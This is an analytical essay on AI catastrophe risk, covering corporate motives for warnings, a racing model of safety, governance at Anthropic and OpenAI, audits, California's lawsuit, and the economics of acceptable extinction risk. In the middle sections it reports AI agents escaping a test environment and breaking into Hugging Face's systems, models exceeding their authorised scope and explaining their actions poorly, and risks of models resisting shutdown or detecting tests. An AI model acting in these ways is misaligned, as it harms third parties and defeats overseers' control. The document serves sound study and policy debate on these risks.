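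Politicians have since moved away from the subject of extinction, giving it less attention at the 2025 Paris AI summit than at the two previous summits. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* welcomed the change because resources were limited. If warnings of extinction had crowded out everything else in 2023, the effect didn't last.

### What a company gains by frightening people

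In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on hype and adds to it. A critic who warns that an app can control voters' minds has accepted the app maker's claim that it works. Vinsel was criticizing academics and journalists more than companies. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he later complained that critics of technology would rather study what is new and fashionable, even if hardly anybody uses it yet, than the technologies that are hurting people now.

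Bender and Hanna apply a similar argument to the companies and to people who fear AI, whom they call doomers. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that doomers and enthusiasts agree that AI is real, imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill everyone or solve every problem. She describes their common ground fairly, since anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity has accepted most of what enthusiasts claim it will be able to do. An investor may notice only that part of the warning. But the two groups hold opposite views on whether people will be better off, which is an important difference.

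A warning can help a company in other ways. It makes the company's managers look responsible, and they may be invited to help write the rules, which could burden smaller competitors more. But it also carries risks for the company, because customers may go elsewhere, governments may regulate, and a plaintiff's lawyer can quote the warning in court. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of what they sold. The comparison is imperfect, because tobacco companies were hiding what cigarettes already did to smokers, while most warnings of extinction concern systems that nobody has built.

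Companies gain most from warnings that are vague, distant and flattering. "Our future models may be too powerful to control" makes a better advertisement than "our current model gives wrong advice about medicines". If warnings were mainly marketing, one would expect companies to talk freely about general dangers and keep quiet about specific faults. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI was trying to restrict discussion of all harms rather than using extinction to distract from present ones. But the agreements would also be consistent with using warnings as advertising if OpenAI wanted to control which dangers the public heard about.

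Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that reading about AI catastrophe gives people a higher opinion of what AI can do. Readers' ratings of its capability to cause existential harm rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But people can believe that AI could cause a disaster without wanting to buy it, and the experiments didn't measure sales or investment.

### Warnings that cost something

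Some people who warn of catastrophe have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He could afford to leave because he and two of his students had sold a start-up to Google for $44 million. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later said that it would let former employees keep their shares. Hanna cites Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, which ends in one version with everyone dead, as a sign that doomers and the people at AI companies are often the same. They often do come from the same circles, but someone who was ready to lose that much money is unlikely to be promoting his old employer.

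Other cases fit the charge better. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It attracted over 30,000 signatures, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the executives who signed the extinction statement believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. But an executive may fear only later systems, or think that quitting would leave the work to someone more reckless. The second belief is convenient, since it lets him do what he would have done anyway, but it could still be true.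 Costly steps are better evidence of belief than signing a statement, and companies have since taken some. OpenAI, for example, shelved a planned model release in September 2026 over safety concerns.

A law professor writing in Undark, who knows many of the signatories, thinks most of them are genuinely worried but suspects there were also other motives behind the statement. This is probably close to the truth, since people can believe what they say and also notice that it helps them.

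### Why motives don't settle the matter

Suppose one house in ten has dangerous wiring. A man who sells rewiring warns the owners of 90% of the dangerous houses and 70% of the safe ones. Among 100 houses he gives 72 warnings, and only nine are right, so an owner who hears his warning should raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to just 12.5%. An electrician with nothing to sell also warns the owners of 90% of the dangerous houses, but only 10% of the safe ones, so half of her warnings are right. The salesman's motive makes his warning very weak evidence, but it doesn't make the wiring safe, so a careful owner would still have it tested.

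A warning from Sam Altman should therefore persuade people less than the same warning from someone who loses money by giving it. But Altman's obvious interest isn't evidence that AI is harmless. Sincerity isn't strong evidence that a prediction is right, either. In 2016 Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. He had no reason to deceive anyone, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

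The TESCREAL critique has the same problem. If Gebru and Torres are right about the link to eugenics, people have good reason to ask whose interests AGI developers have in mind and who sets their goals. But we can't tell from an idea's history whether a machine would escape control. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports a further objection, that the acronym lumps together quite different beliefs.

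The critics have interests as well. Bristow and colleagues describe researchers studying present harms who have struggled for funding and attention. These researchers would presumably gain if fewer people worried about extinction, but that is no reason to disbelieve them about Porcha Woodruff.

### Where the two concerns meet and where they collide

According to Bristow and colleagues, the two camps support many of the same policies, partly because neither trusts companies to police themselves. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argue that solving today's problems could also help prevent extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other catastrophes more likely. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any news would find it harder to respond to a pandemic.

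Incident reporting can address both present harms and catastrophic risks if the rules are broad enough. Developers and users would have to tell a public body when a system caused serious harm or came close to it, so that others could learn from the failure, as airlines do after near misses. That body could record both a false arrest and an AI agent's escape from its test environment. Narrower rules can leave out present harms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents, but it defines these too narrowly to include a false arrest.

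Outside audits could work in a similar way. An auditor with access to a model and legal protection for publishing the results can test whether the model marks down job applicants with foreign names and whether it helps people make a pathogen. The tests require different experts, but the hard work of negotiating access need only be done once.

Some choices do force a trade-off. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which might be the first priority for someone worried about discrimination but would do almost nothing about a system that pursues its own goals. A law that covers only the largest models, like the bill Newsom vetoed, would not apply to the small face-recognition program that led police to Robert Williams.

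The sharpest conflict is over who may have powerful AI. If governments allowed only a few licensed companies to train the most capable models, officials could monitor the work more closely, and fewer people could get hold of a dangerous system. But those companies would gain more of the power that critics such as Gebru think they already abuse. Letting anyone download the models would spread that power, but nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

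## Does commercial pressure make developers less careful?

Executives who fear a catastrophe may still take risks if they expect a rival to overtake them. Each might want the whole industry to slow down but refuse to go first. A mathematical model from 2013 shows how such a race can end in disaster even though every participant wants to avoid that outcome.

### A race that punishes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

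Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions, and when it is close to 0, the most reckless team wins.

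Take two companies with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable it or its rival is. They start with equal precautions, so each has an even chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, and winning rather than losing is worth s to it, so it gains 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it 0.005. Cutting safety therefore pays as long as s is above 0.5. Both companies keep cutting until they reach that level, where neither can do better by changing course alone, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, when teams know nothing about anyone's capability,

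s = µ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Racing is bad for the companies too. If both had stuck to complete safety, each would have had a 50% chance of a successful AI instead of 25%.

In this example, the companies are less careful when they know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose both know that the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it would rather have a 30% chance of success than lose. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.2. More generally, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e. A company that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, because it can win only by being reckless.

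The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it. The exception is when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, because a weak team taking desperate risks is then unlikely to win against a large field.

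Nobody can measure µ or e for real companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The race in the model has a single finish line, whereas AI companies release a new system every few months and can lose customers over a bad one. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong objected that teams might have to make their systems safe in some respects to make them work at all.

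### When customers pay for safety

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't compete by skipping clinical trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, argue that this is most plausibly because regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive to sell. They think the same forces act on AI companies, but more weakly.

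A market rewards safety when customers can tell which product is safer and would suffer from the faults themselves. Few customers can judge the safety of a large AI model, which even its developers don't fully understand, and many of the people it might harm never bought it. Courts can make a company compensate those people, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a $3 billion precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents $10 billion of expected damage. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and its shareholders are better off without the precaution.

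Commercial pressure can therefore make AI more dependable without making it much less likely to cause a catastrophe. A firm whose AI agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. But if a model helps someone build a weapon, the developer doesn't lose the victims' business, because they weren't its customers.

Askell and colleagues also question how much companies gain by being first, since a later entrant can copy what worked and avoid what didn't. If coming second is only a small disadvantage, companies are under little pressure to hurry. Askell and colleagues expect companies to keep up their precautions if they trust one another to do the same, all gain a lot when they do, and risk little if a rival doesn't. It also helps if a company gains little by dropping its precautions and all of them lose badly if everyone does. Companies could still compete on price and quality.

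### A pledge to pause, with a new condition

Anthropic used to promise more caution than the race model predicts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and relied more on published risk reports and plans for safety work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

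This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model when all competitors know each other's capabilities. The leader is only as careful as its lead allows. One can defend the change using the same model, because a company that stops alone loses the race, and the world then faces whatever risks its rival is taking. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and none will pause if they all act on it.

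Anthropic describes similar pressure in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public. After reading it closely, the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will not slow AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. He identifies the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

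Meanwhile, developers were having trouble controlling the systems they already had. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes a series of cases since July 2026 in which agents from leading laboratories exceeded their limits. In the best known, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Most of those incidents may not have involved an attack on anyone.

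CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That is a fair defence of OpenAI but not of the industry, because the laboratories all face competition, which may contribute to the problem. But they also all work with an immature science, so a laboratory with no rivals might have had the same accidents. Internal messages in which managers refused engineers' requests for more time would be much better evidence of commercial pressure than the accidents, and the lawsuit may reveal some.

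### Pauses and a shelved model

Both leading companies paused some of their work in 2026, whereas no team in the race model ever stops. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to better isolate and monitor its training systems. Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (31 August) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September after another incident. It had only recently resumed by mid-November, with its models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

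In late September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its best model. It told reporters that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at explaining to users what it had done. The company did sell a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. They are weaker evidence that the companies had been careful enough before, because each pause in training came after something had gone wrong. A company that trains at full speed until an agent escapes, then stops for two weeks to improve containment, has taken precautions late. The restraint also didn't delay OpenAI much, since it had a new top model on sale about seven weeks after shelving the last one.

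### What OpenAI told customers in November

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, the day after California sued it and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, opens with claims of better results at lower cost, then compares the models with Anthropic's.

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities, with "High" as a serious level and "Critical" as the worst. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both new models reached Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the company's first public model to reach High for self-improvement, which GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* explains as the ability to speed up the development of later models while still needing human supervision. In response, OpenAI widened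 its monitoring and tightened its filters on dangerous requests. In the version for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, released the following week, it accepted a slight rise in unnecessary refusals. These annoy paying customers, so OpenAI did give up something for safety.

It is harder to tell whether GPT-6.2 fixed the fault that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. OpenAI claimed in September that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but the next version fell short in that respect. A general assurance of progress is therefore weak evidence. Customers and regulators could judge the improvement if OpenAI ran the same test of unauthorised behaviour on GPT-6, the shelved GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, and published all three results.

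NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman complained that same week of a "race dynamic in the fog of war", called it a bad thing, and asked for more caution. In the race model, disaster is least likely in complete fog, when teams don't know even their own capability. But companies can see their own progress, so their position is more like that of teams that know only their own capability. Letting such teams see one another's capability would help most when they could accept a rival's success. In the example with low enmity, it lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%, but with high enmity and µ = 2, it raises the chance from 33% to 42%.

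### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Both companies have tried to protect safety decisions from investors through their legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. Musk offered far more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth, so the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they considered him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the price.

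Public benefit corporation status allows directors to be cautious but rarely forces them to be. They decide how to measure the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue over how they balance it against profit. Listed companies with this status, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, have so far been much smaller than the leading AI developers, so there is little experience of what happens when the public benefit would cost tens of billions of dollars.

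Anthropic's second safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose four of the company's seven directors. The founders effectively control the other three seats. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026, according to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust. That majority could delay a model even if Anthropic's managers objected.

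The founders also have a special Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the seven founders decide by majority how to use it. Ordinary investors therefore can't outvote the founders to demand a faster release, but no outsider can force the founders to be careful either. thezvi adds that Google and Amazon, which own large stakes, hold non-voting shares.

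The Trust is weaker than its four seats suggest, because it can be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the Trust in a dispute over, for example, whether to hold a model back for two more months of tests. Any one of the founders, all of whom are very rich, could prevent the Trust's dissolution by dissenting.

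Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a delay that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them at least $2 billion on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which should make them care less about such a loss. But at least $1.6 billion of it would come out of their donations, so a founder who expects those donations to save lives also has an unselfish reason to protect the share price.

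### Warning the people who buy the shares

Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing devotes 93 pages to risks (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist shutdown. Anthropic also warns that if AI builds the next AI, flaws could pass from one model to the next, and new models might arrive too fast for the company to test them properly. Hindustan Times counted about 80 pages of risks in an earlier 261-page draft, compared with 38 of 277 pages for SpaceX.

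Warnings in a prospectus are poor evidence of what its writers believe, because lawyers include them to make it harder for shareholders to sue over the dangers disclosed. Jay Ritter, CBS News' expert on share offerings, notes that companies going public commonly list many risks. Still, few companies have told investors that their product might endanger humanity, and at least some buyers took notice. In the L.A. Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the research firm Sage Road said investors' immediate question was whether misbehaving models would stop Anthropic from growing.

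Anthropic warns investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of their shares. This less dramatic warning may do more to protect safety, because anyone who bought shares after reading it will struggle to argue that the company had no right to delay a profitable model.

What Anthropic spends on safety is better evidence than what it discloses, but few figures are public. Hindustan Times found no safety budget in the draft prospectus. Anthropic has said separately that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. Outsiders can't tell whether competition is reducing that share without figures for other weeks or other companies.

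On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as safety required and would not bend to business or political pressure. Because the founders control more than half the votes, he is better able to keep this promise than most chief executives would be. But the promise is hard to reconcile with the February policy. If Anthropic were level with a rival and unsure whether its newest model was safe, the promise would require it to wait, but the policy, as Semafor describes it, would not.

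### The foundation that owns part of OpenAI

OpenAI's history shows how badly a safeguard can fail when staff own shares. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed Altman. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, other investors and employees with valuable equity pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Three of the directors who had dismissed him were still on the board, and two of them then resigned. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff and money.

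OpenAI later set out to become a more conventional business. CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) reports that the state's lawyers questioned the plan because OpenAI's founding documents dedicate its assets irrevocably to charity. OpenAI completed a compromise restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation without the old limits on investors' profits. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

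The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance its mission and profits. But when the restructuring took effect, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also has a stake in the company, so it has more money to give away if the company does well. Bonta, who negotiated the safety conditions for California, has now named both the foundation and the company as defendants.

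### An accord, auditors and the courts

If company structures leave so much to a few people's judgement, outside pressure might do more to make developers careful. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported.

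In the race model, an unenforceable agreement changes little, because a company gains as much by cutting corners as it would if there were no agreement. The accord could still matter if the audits are good. Companies normally can't see each other's precautions, so each has to assume the worst. If a trusted auditor confirmed that all six were keeping to the same standard, none would have to cut corners merely because it suspected the others of doing so. This would provide the trust that Askell and colleagues list among their conditions for cooperation. But if auditors published only how capable each model was, the leader could see how small its lead is and become less careful.

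The value of an audit also depends on what the auditor is allowed to do. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and METR's 11-week investigation there shows that outsiders can learn things that a company's own announcements leave out. But a company can usually stop inviting an auditor, and an auditor who can publish findings can't necessarily block a release. Anthropic also admits in its draft prospectus that a model may detect that it is being tested, which limits what auditors can learn from the test.

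California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a whole community. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits made through them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

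The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, so the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which OpenAI currently takes in about every two minutes. If the court instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. An order to give up profits could cost even more, and an order to change its testing could slow OpenAI down while its rivals carried on.

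The best reason to think liability could change developers' behaviour is that it makes a company pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. It works well for break-ins and other damage that a company can afford to pay for. It does much less to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay, and nothing if the disaster leaves nobody to sue. Rules for those risks would have to apply before a model is trained or released.

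### Restraint or convenient delay?

OpenAI may have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra as a sacrifice for safety, or simply because it made business sense not to sell a poor product. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then explains its actions badly is dangerous, but also annoying to work with. OpenAI was under investigation at the time and had just disclosed new incidents, so a bad release could have cost it more than a delay. If the delay cut its sales by a tenth for seven weeks, OpenAI lost roughly $670 million, which it could afford in order to avoid another scandal.

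Records of how OpenAI made the decision would help separate the two explanations. If its safety staff had set down beforehand which test result would block the release, and the model failed that test, the fault was probably why OpenAI withheld it. If managers chose the standard after seeing disappointing results, they might have shelved the model even without the fault. It would also matter whether OpenAI's own engineers kept using GPT-6.1. OpenAI accepts that a model can do harm during internal development as well as after release, so keeping it from customers while giving it access to the company's own systems would have removed only part of the danger.

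Even a company that cared only about winning would pause when it was well ahead or when all its rivals had just paused too. The clearest sign of sincere restraint would be a company holding back a model its customers wanted, while a rival was catching up, because the model endangered people who would never buy it. By that standard, the stricter filters on GPT-6.2 are better evidence of restraint than the shelving of GPT-6.1, because OpenAI was refusing paying users' requests, including some harmless ones, in the same week that its main competitor raised $81.3 billion.

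## How much risk of catastrophe could the economic gains justify?

Even very careful developers could not eliminate the risk of catastrophe, so someone has to judge how much risk the gains are worth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) treats the choice as a gamble in which AI either makes people much richer or kills everyone. In this analysis, the highest risk worth taking ranges from 2% to 95%, depending mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer and on whether AI also lengthens their lives.

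### The price of a year of life

American regulators value preventing a death at about $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule justifies its cost. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

Let c be income as a multiple of today's. Two of the formulas Jones considers both give a year of life a value of 6 at today's income, with death counted as zero:

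logarithmic utility: value of a year = 6 + ln c

curvature of 2: value of a year = 7 − 1/c

Curvature is the θ in the earlier interest-rate formula. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1, so each doubling of income adds 0.69 to the value, however rich people already are. With a curvature of 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and no income can raise the value above 7.

Suppose AI will either raise everyone's income tenfold for good or kill everyone at once. The gamble is worth taking if

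chance of survival × value of a year at the new income > 6.

With logarithmic utility, the value rises to 8.3, so people should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%. Unlimited income would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and economists mostly use curvatures above 1. With a curvature of 2, the value rises only to 6.9 and the limit is 13%. Even unlimited income would then raise the limit only to 14%.

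These limits assume that everyone gets the tenfold income. With a curvature of 2, someone whose income only doubled should accept a risk of at most 8%. A worker whose wages stayed flat while the owners of computers got rich should accept no risk.

Jones also considers an AI that a society can run for as long as it likes, with 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, the society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies income by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. With a curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when income is 57% higher and the accumulated risk of extinction is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Nobody can tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2%, so this version of the model is a poor basis for a decision.

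### Why longer lives matter more than money

An AI that doubled people's lifespans without changing their incomes would justify a risk of up to 50%, because two years of life worth 6 each are worth twice as much as one. This result doesn't depend on curvature. When curvature is 2, more money can add at most 1 to the value of a year, while an extra year of life adds 6.

Jones's fuller calculation compares a future with AI to one without it, in which the economy grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. He assumes that AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start.

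| Curvature | 10% growth | Unlimited income at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a curvature of 2, higher income alone could justify much less risk than in the tenfold example. Growth of 2% a year would multiply incomes by ten in about 116 years anyway, so AI mostly gives people that wealth sooner.

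The last column depends on a very large medical gain. American life expectancy rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 77 in 2000, and much of the improvement came from saving infants and children, which doctors can't do again on that scale. If Amodei's compressed century of medical progress added another 30 years to a life of 80, the longer lives alone would justify a risk of 27%. Jones also assumes that lifespans stay where they are without AI. If ordinary medicine and narrow tools such as AlphaFold could raise them to 95, the 15 years that AGI added to reach 110 would justify a risk of only 14%. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on how much of the medical progress needs AGI.

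### From 16% down to 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter limit. They imagine an AI that has taken over the main economic decisions and raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a utility curvature of 1.5 and future well-being discounted at 3% a year, they find that a planner acting for humanity should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. With logarithmic utility, the limit rises to 45%.

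Much of that gap comes from how they value life today. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed for survival, and their results match a calculation in which people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, the minimum would be one dollar a year. With a curvature of 1.5, she already has 99.5% of the well-being that any income could bring, and a year of her life is worth more than 400 times her annual consumption. If a year of life is instead worth six times annual consumption, as Jones assumes, their growth and discount rates give a risk limit of about 16%.

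The 0.28% is therefore too strict to serve as a general rule. Growiec and Prettner themselves urge caution, because economists measure curvature from ordinary choices about saving and risk, and nobody knows whether those measurements describe how people feel about extinction. Jones raises a related doubt about his own formulas, which treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is much worse, and if they are right, all of his limits are too high.

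### What forecasters say the risk is

In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked how likely further progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100%.

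The wording of the question affected the answers. Another version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was higher, at 10%, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The choice of respondents matters even more. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and their median was between 40% and 60%.

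The Forecasting Research Institute got lower estimates in a 2022 tournament. It asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Disempowerment didn't count in either question, which is one reason these figures are hard to compare with the AI Impacts survey.

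Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They don't all mean the same event. Amodei's well-known 10–25% refers to the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", in the wording quoted by *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and people could survive such a disaster. (Researchers have also put the question to 241 language models, for *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), but the models learned from human writing, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.)

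The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is almost exactly Jones's limit of 4.9% for 10% growth with a curvature of 2. Their mean of 16.2% is more than three times that limit, and it is the right figure to use if we consider each researcher equally likely to be right. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far below the limit. If AI doubled lifespans, even the researchers' mean would fall within the limit.

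### Numbers without a track record

In their 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use estimates of existential risk from AI. They say forecasters have neither past cases to calculate from, as car insurers do, nor a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid orbits. A good record on elections and wars doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show whether a forecaster can tell a 1% risk from one of 0.001%, and a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with both estimates.

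Growiec and Prettner accept that human extinction caused by AI has no precedents or close analogies, and decline to predict its probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that experts' subjective estimates still matter for setting priorities, because nobody has access to an objective probability. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, says in the organization's *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. But even a sound survey can establish only what researchers believe. The 5% figure is therefore evidence that the people who build AI take the danger seriously, but very weak evidence of its size.

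The objection is right that the risk can't be estimated precisely, but that doesn't support going ahead, because nobody has a record from which to calculate a risk near zero either. With a curvature of 2 and no gain in lifespan, anyone who wants to build AGI for growth has to be confident that the risk is below about 5%. By Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that confidence is as hard to justify as a prediction of doom. They would reply that AI is an ordinary technology whose risks people can manage as they arise. That reply depends on what AI will be able to do, which also affects how large the gains would be.

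### Why the gains and the risks come together

Jones notes that AI seems most likely to threaten people's existence in the same scenarios where it makes them vastly richer. A system that could do most paid work could also run laboratories, companies and weapons programmes, while one that still needed constant correction would be much less able to overpower anyone. The largest gains and the largest risks both depend on AI becoming this capable, so anyone who doubts that it will should expect less of both.

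Doubt about whether AGI will arrive doesn't make the gamble any better, because it lowers the chance of the gains and the chance of catastrophe by the same proportion. Suppose AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving and would then have a 10% chance of killing everyone. The overall risk is only 2%, but the chance of getting the tenfold income is also only one in five. The 13% limit for a tenfold income should therefore be compared with the 10% risk, however likely AGI is.

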